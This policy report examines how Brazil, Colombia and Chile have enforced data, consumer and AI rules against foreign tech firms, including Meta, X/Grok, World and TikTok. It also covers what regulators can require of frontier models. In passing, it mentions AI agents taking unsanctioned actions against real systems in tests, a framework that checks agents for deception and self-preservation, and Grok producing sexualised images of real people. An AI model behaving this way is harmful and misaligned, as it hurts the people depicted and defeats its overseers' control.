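In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on public posts on its platforms. The ANPD opened an inspection without waiting for a complaint and on 2 July ordered Meta to stop. The penalty for disobeying was R$50,000 a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*.

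The legal basis was the LGPD. Meta relied on "legitimate interests", a ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if it respects people's rights and reasonable expectations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains that the ANPD doubted this ground was valid here. Posts can reveal a person's politics, religion or sexual life, and the LGPD has stricter rules for such data. People who had shared photos with their families years earlier also had no reason to expect Meta to train a model on those photos.

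The ANPD also compared how Meta treated Brazilians and Europeans. Meta had told EU users about the change by email and in its apps. Brazilians could learn of it only by visiting the company's privacy centre, and they had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the board refused, because Meta had promised safeguards without giving dates or evidence. But it gave Meta five more working days to confirm that the training had stopped, after Meta said the first deadline was technically impossible. TRPlane reported that Meta also paused the rollout of its AI assistant in Brazil.

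The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, 59 days after imposing it. Meta had agreed to notify users by email and in the app at least 30 days before it began training, and to give users and non-users a simpler opt-out form. It also promised to replace identifying details with codes before training. The ban on using the data of people under 18 stayed in place.

Meta would have owed about R$3 million if it had disobeyed for all 59 days, so the fine is unlikely to be why it complied. The delay to its AI products, in a country with 102 million active Facebook users, probably mattered more.

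The ANPD's order left open whether legitimate interests can ever justify AI training. It is unclear whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' posts before July, and the ANPD did not specify what should happen to that data if it had. The ANPD also did not explain how Meta would keep children's posts out of its training set, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

### Grok and the subsidiary that said it had no control

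Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. Around the end of 2025, people used it on a large scale to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced more than 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show minors (Dias, 2026, *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*).

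ANPD inspectors tested the free versions of Grok between 9 and 16 January 2026, using photographs of one of their colleagues, and described the results in a technical note (ANPD, 2026). When they asked for nude images of a named person without supplying a photo, Grok blurred the result and refused to remove the blur. When they uploaded real photographs, it changed the person's clothes and placed them in a sexualised setting. The inspectors needed neither X's cooperation nor a machine-learning engineer to run these simple tests.

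In the note, the ANPD also concluded that a synthetic image of an identifiable person is that person's personal data, so generating one counts as processing data under the LGPD. On this reading, the law protects people who have never used X. The ANPD rejected the idea that X was a neutral host for its users' content, because X had deliberately built Grok into its platform.

On 20 January the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the consumer secretariat, Senacon, sent X a joint recommendation. Among other things, it asked X to write an impact assessment for Grok's image generation and to set up procedures within 30 days to find and remove such images, according to IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil*. A recommendation carries no penalty. Idec, a consumer group, compared it to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire". The group had asked prosecutors to suspend Grok.

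X's Brazilian subsidiary replied that X Brasil, X Corp and xAI were separate companies and that it had no technical or legal means to intervene in the platform. Mariana Valente, a law professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Dias that Brazilian courts had long rejected this argument. The argument can still take up an authority's time. In August, X (2026) gave the electoral authorities a compliance plan for the 2026 elections that covered both the social network and Grok, so it could answer for both despite the separation when election rules required it to.

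In mid-January X announced that it would stop Grok from creating undressed images of real people in countries where this is illegal, but Firstpost noted that it was unclear which countries those were. Countries with no law on the subject might have got no protection. X later told the Brazilian government that it had blocked such images for all users worldwide on 20 January.

Brazilian authorities found in preliminary tests that the failures continued. Reuters reporters also got sexualised images of themselves in 29 of 43 attempts, though some attempts came before the date X gave for its fix.

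On 11 February the ANPD and Senacon ordered X to prevent these images in every version of Grok and to prove within five business days that its measures worked. The prosecutors demanded monthly reports. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* records that X risked fines and court action if it did not comply.

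The case then slowed down. By April, X had sent evidence that consisted largely of its own declarations, and observers expected a preliminary decision by the end of June, according to *Brazil's probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June* (Figueiredo, 2026). In June, an investigation found that Grok was still producing pornographic deepfakes of celebrities and politicians, according to *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026). The ANPD does not appear to have announced a sanction against X by late November. On 27 November, it was checking AI platforms' safeguards against such images with the justice ministry and the federal police, according to *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026).

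X had less reason to cooperate than Meta did. Meta could not go ahead with its plans until the ANPD lifted its order, whereas Grok was already running and X could keep it running while the authorities reviewed its letters. An interim order is therefore much more useful close to a launch than months later.

The demand for information failed in a way that an AI law could fix. In a separate inspection, begun in 2024, of how X trained Grok, X had told the ANPD that its safety team rated the overall risks as minimal. The safeguards X described covered only text. X then gave Grok tools for manipulating photographs, which made the assessment out of date. If the law had required X to update the assessment whenever a system gained a new capability, the ANPD could have demanded the new version, and X would have clearly broken the law if it had not written one.

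### Brazil suspends X

Two years earlier, Brazil had blocked X after Musk refused to obey Supreme Court orders to suspend accounts linked to people involved in the attempted coup of 8 January 2023. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, which left nobody in the country to receive the court's orders. On 30 August Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended the network throughout Brazil until it obeyed, paid its fines and named a legal representative.

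The court also held companies in the same economic group jointly liable and collected X's fines from the bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company. The ruling matters beyond X because Meta had also argued, in a 2024 competition case, that its companies were legally separate, but it helps only where the group has assets to seize.

X briefly got around the block in September by moving its traffic to Cloudflare, a network that many other websites share. The service returned on 8 October, after 39 days. By then X had blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid R$28.6 million.

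Brazil's suspension of X worked because the company wanted to come back. But around 20 million people lost the service while it was blocked, and a regulator could hardly suspend a chatbot every time it breaks a rule. Washington's later trade complaints about Brazil's platform rules also suggest that regulating American companies can lead to trade disputes.

A narrower option is to suspend one feature. *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* (Panho, 2026) reports that the ANPD suspended live streams on the chat platform Discord in August 2026 before turning its attention to other services, including ChatGPT. A similar order against Grok's photo editing would have stopped most of the harm and left the rest of X alone.

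### Colombia closes World's iris scanners

World, formerly Worldcoin, gives people a digital credential to prove that they are human. To get one, a person lets a device called an Orb photograph their irises. World and its developer, Tools for Humanity, began scanning in Colombia in the first half of 2024 and paid participants.

Colombia's data protection authority, the SIC, brought charges against Worldcoin in August 2024, according to The Block's *Worldcoin faces scrutiny from Colombian authorities for alleged privacy violations* (2024). On 3 October 2025 it ordered the immediate and permanent closure of the operation, by then called World, and the deletion of all iris codes. Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures* reported that World had opened its largest shop yet in Bogotá less than two months earlier. The companies appealed, and the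 SIC confirmed the order in full on 18 June 2026, 22 months after the charges.

Under Law 1581 of 2012, Colombia's data protection statute, the SIC found that the companies had not obtained valid consent, because payment had influenced people's decision to hand over sensitive data, and that they had explained their purposes poorly. World's technical safeguards did not change the result. *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation* (Moss, 2026) reports that the SIC considers encrypted or fragmented data not anonymous if the system can single out one person. The SIC also held that the law binds foreign companies wherever they are domiciled.

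This is the firmest outcome of the four, largely because World's product needed devices, premises and staff in Colombia, all of which an inspector can find. Deletion will be harder to enforce, since the SIC would have to confirm that no copies remain abroad. The order may also not have taken effect immediately, despite its wording, because administrative appeals in Colombia normally suspend an order until the authority decides them.

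### The slow route to a large fine

These disputes ended or stalled without an ordinary fine from a data protection authority. The ANPD has since imposed a large one, fining ByteDance, TikTok's owner, R$153.7 million on 25 August 2026 for five breaches of the LGPD concerning children's data. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data protection watchdog fines TikTok* (2026) notes that this far exceeded everything the authority had collected before. Ávila (2026), in *Como a multa de R$ 14 mil à Telekall escalou*, argues that such fines were foreseeable and will make compliance a cash and balance-sheet problem for companies.

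The ANPD's announcement (2026) lists changes to the product as well. ByteDance must delete the data it collected unlawfully. It also agreed to put accounts of under-16s on the most restrictive privacy settings and to show no advertisements in Brazil to people who watch without an account. ByteDance could still appeal against the fine.

The ANPD served the charges on ByteDance's Brazilian subsidiary on 8 November 2024, according to the ANPD's *Relatório de Instrução* (2026), so this sanction took about 21 months. When the ANPD's first president left in November 2026, 28 sanction proceedings, 78% of the total, were still pending, according to Queiroz's *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (2026). This implies that the authority had finished only about eight.

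Regulators also face delays with domestic organizations. In June, the ANPD was considering proceedings against 21 public bodies and companies that had ignored its orders to name a data protection officer and open a contact channel, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026). An authority that struggles to obtain contact details from a Brazilian public body will find it even harder to obtain test results from an AI developer.

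### What each case changed

| Case | Data use | Product settings | Local presence | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | No training on minors' data; 30 days' notice for others | Simpler opt-out | None | No known change |
| X, 2024 | None | Accounts blocked by court order | New legal representative | Not at issue |
| Grok, 2026 | Under separate inspection | Some image requests blocked, with later failures | None | No proof of change |
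| World, 2024–26 | Deletion ordered | None | Operation closed | Not at issue |
| TikTok, 2024–26 | Deletion ordered | Stricter settings for children | None | Not at issue |

The authorities mostly obtained changes to notices, settings and data collection, which are the easiest things for a company to vary by country. TikTok's promise to stop showing advertisements to people without an account, for example, covers only Brazil. None of the cases demonstrably changed a trained model. Removing the influence of certain data from a finished model is difficult and may require retraining it, and the authority would need access to the company's systems to verify the removal. Meta's case came closest, because excluding children's posts should affect the models it trains later.

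### Why Brazil could win terms

Brazil's main advantage is its size. If a separate notice and opt-out form cost Meta US$1 million, that would be about one cent for each of Brazil's 102 million active Facebook users. In a country with 3 million users, it would be 33 cents each, and the company would have more reason to postpone the product there. Because Brazil is so large, global companies also usually have a subsidiary, bank accounts and advertisers in the country.

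Brazil's institutions also helped. Consumer officials and prosecutors joined the ANPD in the Grok case, and the courts had already held related companies jointly liable. A country with one small authority and slower courts would have fewer ways to keep pressing a foreign company to comply.

But part of what Brazil won was modest. The ANPD asked Meta for notices like those Europeans were already getting, which probably made it easier for Meta to agree. A smaller country could make similar requests. Uruguay's authority, for example, could ask a developer to give Uruguayans the opt-out it already offers in Brazil. The company could comply with little effort, and a refusal would be awkward to explain in public. Getting a company to agree to something that no other country has would be much harder.

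Colombia's case suggests a second exception. A regulator in a medium-sized market can stop a business that depends on local premises without the company's agreement. The same regulator would have far less control over a chatbot that Colombians reach through a website.

### How large the fines are

The risk-based bill before Chile's Senate has a maximum fine of 20,000 monthly tax units, about US$1.4 million. Anthropic had revenue of US$17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, which is about the amount of the maximum fine every eleven minutes.

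The table applies the same measure to other penalties, converting at R$5.50 to the dollar. The EU's fines depend on worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so the table uses four times that, $5.6 billion, as an estimate for the full year.

| Penalty | Approximate amount | Time for Anthropic to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One day of the fine the ANPD threatened against Meta | US$9,000 | 4 seconds |
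| Chile's risk-based bill, maximum | US$1.4 million | 11 minutes |
| Brazil's PL 2338/2023, maximum per infringement | US$9 million | 71 minutes |
| The ANPD's fine on ByteDance | US$28 million | 3.6 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model duties (3%) | US$168 million | 22 hours |
| EU AI Act, banned practices (7%) | US$392 million | 51 hours |

European fines rise with a company's revenue. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a full year, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue. Chile's maximum fine would equal eleven minutes of revenue. The EU fine is based on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind a company growing this fast.

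PL 2338/2023 limits fines to 2% of a company's turnover in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infringement. The cap takes effect once turnover passes R$2.5 billion, so a company earning R$10 billion in Brazil could be fined at most 0.5% of its turnover for each infringement. An authority can exceed R$50 million in total by finding several infringements. The LGPD has the same cap, and the ANPD fined ByteDance well over R$50 million by finding five breaches.

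Comparing a national fine with worldwide revenue understates its effect, because a company deciding whether to obey a Chilean order will compare the cost with what it earns in Chile. If it earned $20 million a year there, a fine of $1.4 million would be 7% of that, the same percentage as the EU's top rate. The fine would hurt the local business, but it might still be less than the cost of retraining a model. Chilean legislators could raise the maximum fine or charge it for each day of delay, as the EU's AI Office already can.

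### Chile and the question of domicile

Higher fines have no effect on companies that the law does not cover. The Chilean bill covers foreign companies only if they are domiciled in Chile, according to the Senate's summary in CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*.

Chile's AI bill would apply to a Santiago bank that builds a loan assistant on a US model, but not to the model's developer if it has no Chilean company. If a student in Valparaíso subscribes to a chatbot on such a developer's own website, a Chilean authority may have nobody to fine. A developer that does have a Chilean subsidiary could even escape the law by closing it. In Brazil, by contrast, X was suspended partly because it closed its local office.

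Under the government's substitute text, how far a case could extend to foreign companies would depend on which sector or general law applied. The postponed data protection law will cover foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Chile. Cases where an AI system causes harm without misusing personal data would fall under other laws, such as consumer or health law, each with its own fines and rules on foreign companies.

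Congress could close much of this gap with two short clauses. One would apply the law to anyone who offers an AI system to people in Chile, wherever the provider is based. The other would require large foreign providers to name a person in Chile who can receive orders and must answer them. The second clause would need careful drafting, because Chile's free trade agreement with the United States generally prevents Chile from requiring US service suppliers to keep a local office. Requiring a named agent who accepts documents is less demanding than requiring an office, and it would make it harder for a subsidiary to reply, as X Brasil did, that somebody else is in charge.

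## What local rules can demand of frontier AI models

A country that extends its law to foreign AI companies still has to decide what to require of them. The Latin American orders of 2024 to 2026 dealt with notices, settings and data. Some of the most serious risks of frontier models, such as skill at hacking, arise during training, and no authority in the region is involved in that stage.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

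Schwab and colleagues wanted to know what jurisdictions in this position require. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, Chile and Peru. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing systemic risk
- evaluating models, or verifying claims about them
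- banning uses or capabilities, and noticing when somebody breaks the ban
- reporting serious incidents

The researchers worked from the legal texts, not from summaries or news reports. Claude Opus, an AI model, helped them find and classify most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one. When a complete search of an area found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

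The search produced 101 instruments (laws, guidelines, strategies and bills) with 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 of these provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Only five of the twenty binding instruments define the kind of AI they cover.

The shortage of binding law is worst in evaluation. Of 136 provisions on testing or verifying AI, six are binding. Ninety of the 136 allow or require organisations to check their own systems, and most provisions that name a test don't define a passing result.

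South Korea may be an exception to Schwab and colleagues' finding that only the EU legally requires model developers to conduct evaluations. Their detailed count includes Article 30 of the Korean AI law. The discrepancy may arise because that law applies to "AI business operators", a term that covers both developers and deployers. No Latin American country in the study imposes such a requirement on developers.

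| Area | Brazil | Chile | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Binding, in sector rules | Proposed | None |
| Evaluation and verification | Binding, in sector rules | Proposed | None |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Binding | Proposed | Binding, in criminal law |
| Serious incident reporting | Binding, in sector rules | None | None |
| Definition of general-purpose AI or a subtype | Yes | Only in the bill | None |

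Brazil is one of only five jurisdictions in this comparison with more than one provision in every area. But three of its four provisions on incident reporting are in PL 2338/2023, a bill that has not passed, and the one in force applies to courts.

The study classifies what texts require, so it can't show whether anybody sends the required reports or whether an authority has staff to read them. It normally counts one provision per section of a text, so Brazil's 18 binding provisions measure how much its rules cover, not how strict they are. The study's four areas also come partly from the EU AI Act, so it is unsurprising that the EU covers them most fully.

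For Latin America, the study's most important limit is that it excludes general rules that do not address risks specific to general-purpose AI. This is apparently why it omits Peru's 2025 decree and the data protection law that Brazil's ANPD used against Meta and X. Its count therefore leaves out the region's most effective actions against foreign AI companies.

### The Brazilian rules already in force

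Brazil's most complete AI rule applies to its courts. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration, adopted it as Resolution 615 in March 2025. Courts must assess the impact of the AI they adopt, and audits must cover those assessments. Courts must also report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours or face a corrective order.

Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four elements: who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens to those who don't send it. Across all twenty jurisdictions, they found only three provisions that state both a deadline and a consequence, the Brazilian resolution and two European ones. They count the resolution among Brazil's binding rules, although their reference list labels it soft law.

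Resolution 615 puts no duty on the company that trained the model. If an AI assistant generates a fake precedent and a judge in Recife cites it, the court may have to report the error to another public body, but the company does not have to explain the error or even receive the report.

Resolution 23.755, which the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) adopted in 2026, covers synthetic campaign material, such as a fake video of a candidate. It binds whoever distributes the material but, again, not the developer of the model that produced it. X's compliance plan for the 2026 elections covered Grok, but X also distributes what Grok produces. A developer that only sells access to a model would probably not have to write such a plan.

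Brazil's third binding instrument is a criminal statute covering people who misuse AI. All three instruments bind people and institutions that Brazilian authorities could already reach. Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Roughly four in five of the 144 public bodies they recorded existed before taking on any role in AI.

### What PL 2338/2023 would ask of model developers

Brazil's general AI bill would directly require model developers to assess risks and, for systems with systemic risk, to document tests and remaining risks.

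An earlier version of the bill required developers of generative AI to identify, analyse and reduce foreseeable risks before selling a system, including risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information. Zanatta and Rielli report that the Senate committee removed this requirement from the version it approved in December 2024. A developer could therefore document a serious risk, release the model anyway and perhaps still meet the duties specific to these models. The regulator would have to rely on the bill's bans or its high-risk rules to intervene.

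Two other features narrow the duties. The bill exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, as long as the developer respects consumer, environmental and data protection law. This exemption would probably cover the AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems in the tests disclosed in July 2026. The bill also ties systemic risk to fundamental rights. The ANPD could argue that a model's skill at attacking power grids threatens such rights, but the EU's regulator does not need to make that argument because the EU's Code of Practice lists risks of this kind.

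Developers would also have to report incidents, but the bill leaves the deadline to sector authorities. Until an authority sets one, it would be hard to prove that a company had reported too late. The ANPD could solve this with a general rule that copies the courts' 72-hour deadline. It could also reduce the work of deciding which models carry systemic risk by presuming that any model that meets the EU's threshold does.

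These clauses may still change. In June 2026 the Chamber was still drafting its own text and wanted an agreement with the Senate before voting, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026).

### What a regulator can do with public material

A regulator in Lima or Bogotá can begin overseeing AI models before a law on them exists. It can read the system cards in which developers describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. It can also use outside evaluators' reports, some disclosures required by the EU, and a customer account, which anybody can open. These sources help much more with some of the five steps of oversight than with others.

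Developers announce their models, so a regulator mainly needs to find out who uses them. A supervisor can ask the organisations it already supervises. For example, a central bank could tell each bank to list the models it uses, with the version, task and supplier of each. Schwab and colleagues found one such provision, which directs a financial supervisor to build an overall picture of its licensees' AI but depends on voluntary reports.

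System cards are free to read, but developers decide what goes in them. EU law also requires a public summary of the training content, but safety reports go to regulators in Brussels. A Chilean bank could ask its supplier for the technical information that a Spanish bank receives under EU law, and its supervisor could then ask the bank for a copy. The supplier may refuse, because it can limit its compliance with EU rules to Europe.

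Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models before release, but only because developers let them. Some evaluators reported in early 2026 that this access was inconsistent and lasted days rather than weeks. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluators' reports also seldom describe this access or any conflicts of interest. The quality of reporting varied even within companies, with average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 on a thoroughness scale from 0 to 2. Reporting may have improved since, but a regulator should still check who had what access before relying on a result.

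A regulator with a customer account can test for faults that a developer in California may never look for, such as bad medical advice in Quechua or fake images of Colombian politicians. The ANPD's inspectors did this with Grok. Test cases are also easier to obtain than in a benefits audit, because a tester can write a thousand of them and send them to a chatbot in a few days.

Deployers can test agents before giving them access to real systems. Government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales must use an assessment framework that includes questions about whether they can shut a system down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. A health ministry could ask the same questions of any supplier that wants to connect an agent to hospital records.

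A tester with customer access sees a model only with its safeguards on. If the model refuses to help with an attack, the tester cannot tell whether it could have helped without them. The developer can also update the model after the test, so a regulator needs to keep its test questions and run them again.

A health regulator can tell a hospital to disconnect an AI agent. A regulator can order the developer to make changes only where another law gives it that power, as data protection law did against Meta. Better-equipped governments have a similar problem, since most of their AI evaluation bodies can't act on what they find.

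Public databases give regulators limited help in learning of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but it includes only those that somebody made public. A regulator can learn more by adding AI to a reporting channel that already works. India's computer emergency team did this by listing AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations must report within six hours. A Latin American cybersecurity authority with similar powers could probably do the same by issuing a circular.

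### Claude Mythos Preview and access to the newest models

All of these methods except reading depend on the developer selling the model to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them.

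A government outside the programme could read that review but could not repeat the tests or use the model to look for weaknesses in its own tax or hospital systems. No local law would have changed this, because a state can forbid the sale of a model but has few ways to make a foreign company sell one. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a rule that prohibits offensive hacking capabilities, so even a government with full access would have had no specific standard to apply.

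Models of this class were restricted only briefly. On 9 June Anthropic launched one, Claude Fable 5, for general use. The company said at launch that the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This was a sensible precaution, but it makes testing harder, because an inspector who used an ordinary account to ask about hacking might have been measuring the weaker model.

Forethought, a research organisation, treats the Mythos episode as a warning that countries without frontier developers could lose access to the best models. It wants these countries to insist on the same commercial terms as US companies. This complicates regulation, because a country asking a developer for access is in a poor position to threaten to exclude it from the local market.

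### Open-weight models

Open-weight models create the opposite problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models.

A clinic in Cusco could download an open-weight model and run it on its own server without the developer knowing. The developer could not monitor or withdraw that copy, and someone may have retrained it to remove its safeguards. An order to the developer would therefore not affect the clinic's copy, even if the developer complied.

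Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would cover open-weight developers because its definitions of developer and distributor include those who charge nothing. But a developer with no sales in Brazil would have little reason to answer the ANPD, the country's data protection authority. When a clinic uses an open-weight model, supervision has to start with the clinic, which chose the model and decided what it could do.

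Published documents may not help the clinic much. Staufer and colleagues gave the reports on DeepSeek's R1 and an early Mistral model, both open-weight, an average score of 0.22 out of 2, the lowest in the sample. Open-weight developers can do better, since Cohere's report on its Aya model scored 1.33.

For testers, though, open weights are an advantage. A university in São Paulo can run the model without an outside filter, examine its internal workings and keep a copy, so its results stay valid for that version. A government that wants to train its first AI evaluators could start with these models, since it needs nobody's permission to use them.

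### When an agent harms patients

Suppose a local software company builds an AI agent on a US developer's model and sells it to a hospital to manage pharmacy orders. While clearing duplicates, the agent deletes valid orders, and several patients miss doses of a blood thinner. Nobody has broken into the system, no data have leaked and the pharmacy software is still running.

The table shows which AI rules apply as of early December 2026.

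| | Duty to report it as an AI incident | AI rules that matter anyway | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | None | The medical council's resolution leaves the final treatment decision to the doctor | PL 2338/2023, which has a reporting duty but no deadline |
| Lima | None found by Schwab and colleagues | The 2025 decree requires an impact analysis for high-risk AI from public hospitals, but not private ones | Some duties under the decree start later |
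| Santiago | None | No general AI law | A bill that the government wants to replace with a lighter text |

No AI rule in force in the three cities appears to require the hospital, the software company or the US developer to report what happened. Laws on patient safety, medical devices, data breaches and cybersecurity may require hospitals or manufacturers to notify an authority, depending on the country and the harm. In Brazil, for example, the hospital might have to notify the ANPD if the deleted orders count as a loss of personal data.

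These reporting channels were designed for other kinds of failure. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure may not trigger a report if it causes no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction. Even when a hospital does send a report, the form may have no place for the model's name or the agent's permissions, so an official reading about missing orders might never learn that an AI agent had deleted them.

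The US developer may have duties elsewhere. If EU law classes its model as carrying systemic risk, the developer has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and a failure in São Paulo might count. But the developer would first have to hear about the failure from the software company, and its report would go to European authorities. California's law covers only critical safety incidents, so it probably doesn't apply to missed doses in one hospital.

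If PL 2338/2023 were in force, the hospital would be a deployer and the software company a developer. The agent would be high-risk if it counted as an aid to medical procedures with significant risks to health. The health regulator, Anvisa, would probably receive the report. The hospital could ask for information about the model from the US company, which could withhold trade secrets.

A health ministry does not need a general AI law to cover much of this. It could extend its existing reporting rules to any case in which an AI system's action or advice contributed to serious harm. The Brazilian courts' 72-hour deadline is a workable model. The report should state:

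- the product, the underlying model and its version
- what the agent had permission to do
- the log of its actions
- whether a person approved them
- whether the supplier has told the model's developer

Public hospitals could make the last point a condition of purchase.

If the same agent deleted orders in Lima a week later, the Peruvian authorities might treat it as a new problem. In the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports from different companies and looking for patterns.

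### Whether to regulate the model or its use

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues to AI safety advocates that governments without frontier developers should stop trying to control how others build the models, and he gives four main reasons.

He thinks enforcement is fragile because a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the US government for help. He considers the EU's Code of Practice well made but doubts that Europe could enforce it once it placed a real burden on companies. He also thinks the conditions that helped the GDPR spread are gone. Officials negotiated that law while few politicians were paying attention, whereas AI and foreign regulation of US companies are now major political issues.

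He gives two other reasons. A country has limited influence in Washington and would be using it on rules that mostly benefit the rest of the world. Advocates who ask for such rules also lose credibility at home, and they use up time and money that could go to problems their governments can solve. He would rather they worked on defences against AI misuse, protecting workers and public revenue, and national AI strategy. A related paper, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), argues that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

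Leicht writes mainly about Europe and other rich allies of the United States, but his argument seems to apply even more strongly to Latin America. If the EU cannot enforce a costly rule, Peru almost certainly can't. The region's record partly supports him, since no authority there has yet obtained a proven change to a trained model.

However, his case against regulating models is weaker when a rule asks only for evidence, such as documents the company has already sent to Brussels, because the company has less reason to ask Washington to intervene. Some of his predictions are also untested, since the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, seven months after he published the essay.

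Schwab and colleagues disagree with him less than they appear to. They find that most rules in their sample already apply to deployers, public buyers, platforms and supervised companies, so these governments have largely done what he recommends. They reply that governments can still place demands on models through the relationships they already have.

Procurement is the most practical route. Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI uses checklists that require testing before release and again after a major model update. Companies must comply to win a contract, though the guideline creates no general legal duty. Latin American ministries could copy this without a new AI law. Even Argentina could, because its promise to the United States not to demand source code does not cover procurement.

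Supervisors can put similar pressure on developers through the firms they license, since those firms are the developers' customers. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's 2026 guidance tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not formally binding, but an expert who reviewed the study said it works like binding law because a bank that ignores it risks its licence. A Brazilian or Colombian supervisor could tell its banks not to use a model for credit decisions unless the supplier provides test results and notice of updates.

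A customer can negotiate for evidence only if its business matters to the developer. A large bank can probably do so, but a provincial hospital will get the standard contract. Several governments that agreed on the same short list of evidence would have more bargaining power, and they could share the cost of checking it.

Market access is the hardest route. South Korea shows that a country without a frontier developer can put binding duties on models. Its rules apply to models that reach 10^26 operations in training, ten times the EU's threshold, are state of the art, and meet a test of severity. The rules took effect only in January 2026, so Korea's example does not yet show that enforcement would work. A Latin American government that threatened to exclude a model would also threaten local companies that rely on it. The threat is most believable when it targets a single harmful feature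 or when comparable models are available.

Leicht accepts some conditions on purchases. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he distinguishes between asking every supplier for the same evidence and favouring domestic suppliers. He sees favouring domestic suppliers as a first step towards protectionism that would leave these countries further behind. He does support a group of allied democracies building their own frontier models, which he told Tom Reed in an interview they could do for about $500 billion over four years. Few Latin American governments could contribute much to that, but all of them could write the same evidence requirements into their contracts.

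## Sharing oversight capacity between countries

Any authority in the region could have repeated the ANPD's tests of Grok in an afternoon and gathered evidence for its own case. But it could not have relied on the ANPD's order against X, because an authority's power to give a company orders and fine it comes from its own country's law.

Countries can share much of the work that leads up to a regulatory order. Authorities can split an investigation, with one asking about training data and another about age checks, although confidentiality rules may stop them from exchanging a company's files. They can reuse each other's test results for the same version of a model in the same language. A government can lend another country an auditor, who will still need permission under local law to see the records. Training courses and model laws are the easiest to share, but each country still needs people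 to use them.

Governments can pool the power to sanction only by treaty, as EU members did when they let the Commission fine AI model providers. In Latin America, the Andean Community (Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru) lets its secretariat fine companies for anti-competitive conduct that crosses members' borders. The region's arrangements on AI are much looser.

| Arrangement | Latin American participants | Output on AI | Binding? |
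|---|---|---|---|
| Ibero-American Data Protection Network | Data protection authorities from much of the region | Recommendations; a joint action on ChatGPT | No |
| Ministerial process begun in Santiago | Most governments | Declarations and a work plan | No |
| UNESCO readiness assessments | Any member state that takes part | Country reports | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it | A treaty | Only on states that ratify it |
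| International network of AI measurement institutes | None | Guidance on testing | No |

### The joint action on ChatGPT

The RIPD, a network of data protection authorities, announced coordinated action against ChatGPT on 8 May 2023. Its authorities were concerned about OpenAI's legal basis for processing personal data, transfers to third parties, weak age controls and security, according to DataGuidance's *International* (2023). Sixteen authorities took part. They had never coordinated their supervision in this way before, according to IAPP's *RIPD launches coordinated action against ChatGPT*.

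Each authority used only its own powers. In Colombia, the SIC opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had taken the measures required to demonstrate compliance with the country's data protection law. It also advised users to read ChatGPT's privacy policy before entering personal data.

The Ibero-American Network does not appear to have published a joint finding from its ChatGPT investigation. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Ibero-American Network coordinated action in investigation into ChatGPT data processing practices* lists only the announcement. Some authorities may have learned from one another in private, but the action has given users and legislators very little to judge.

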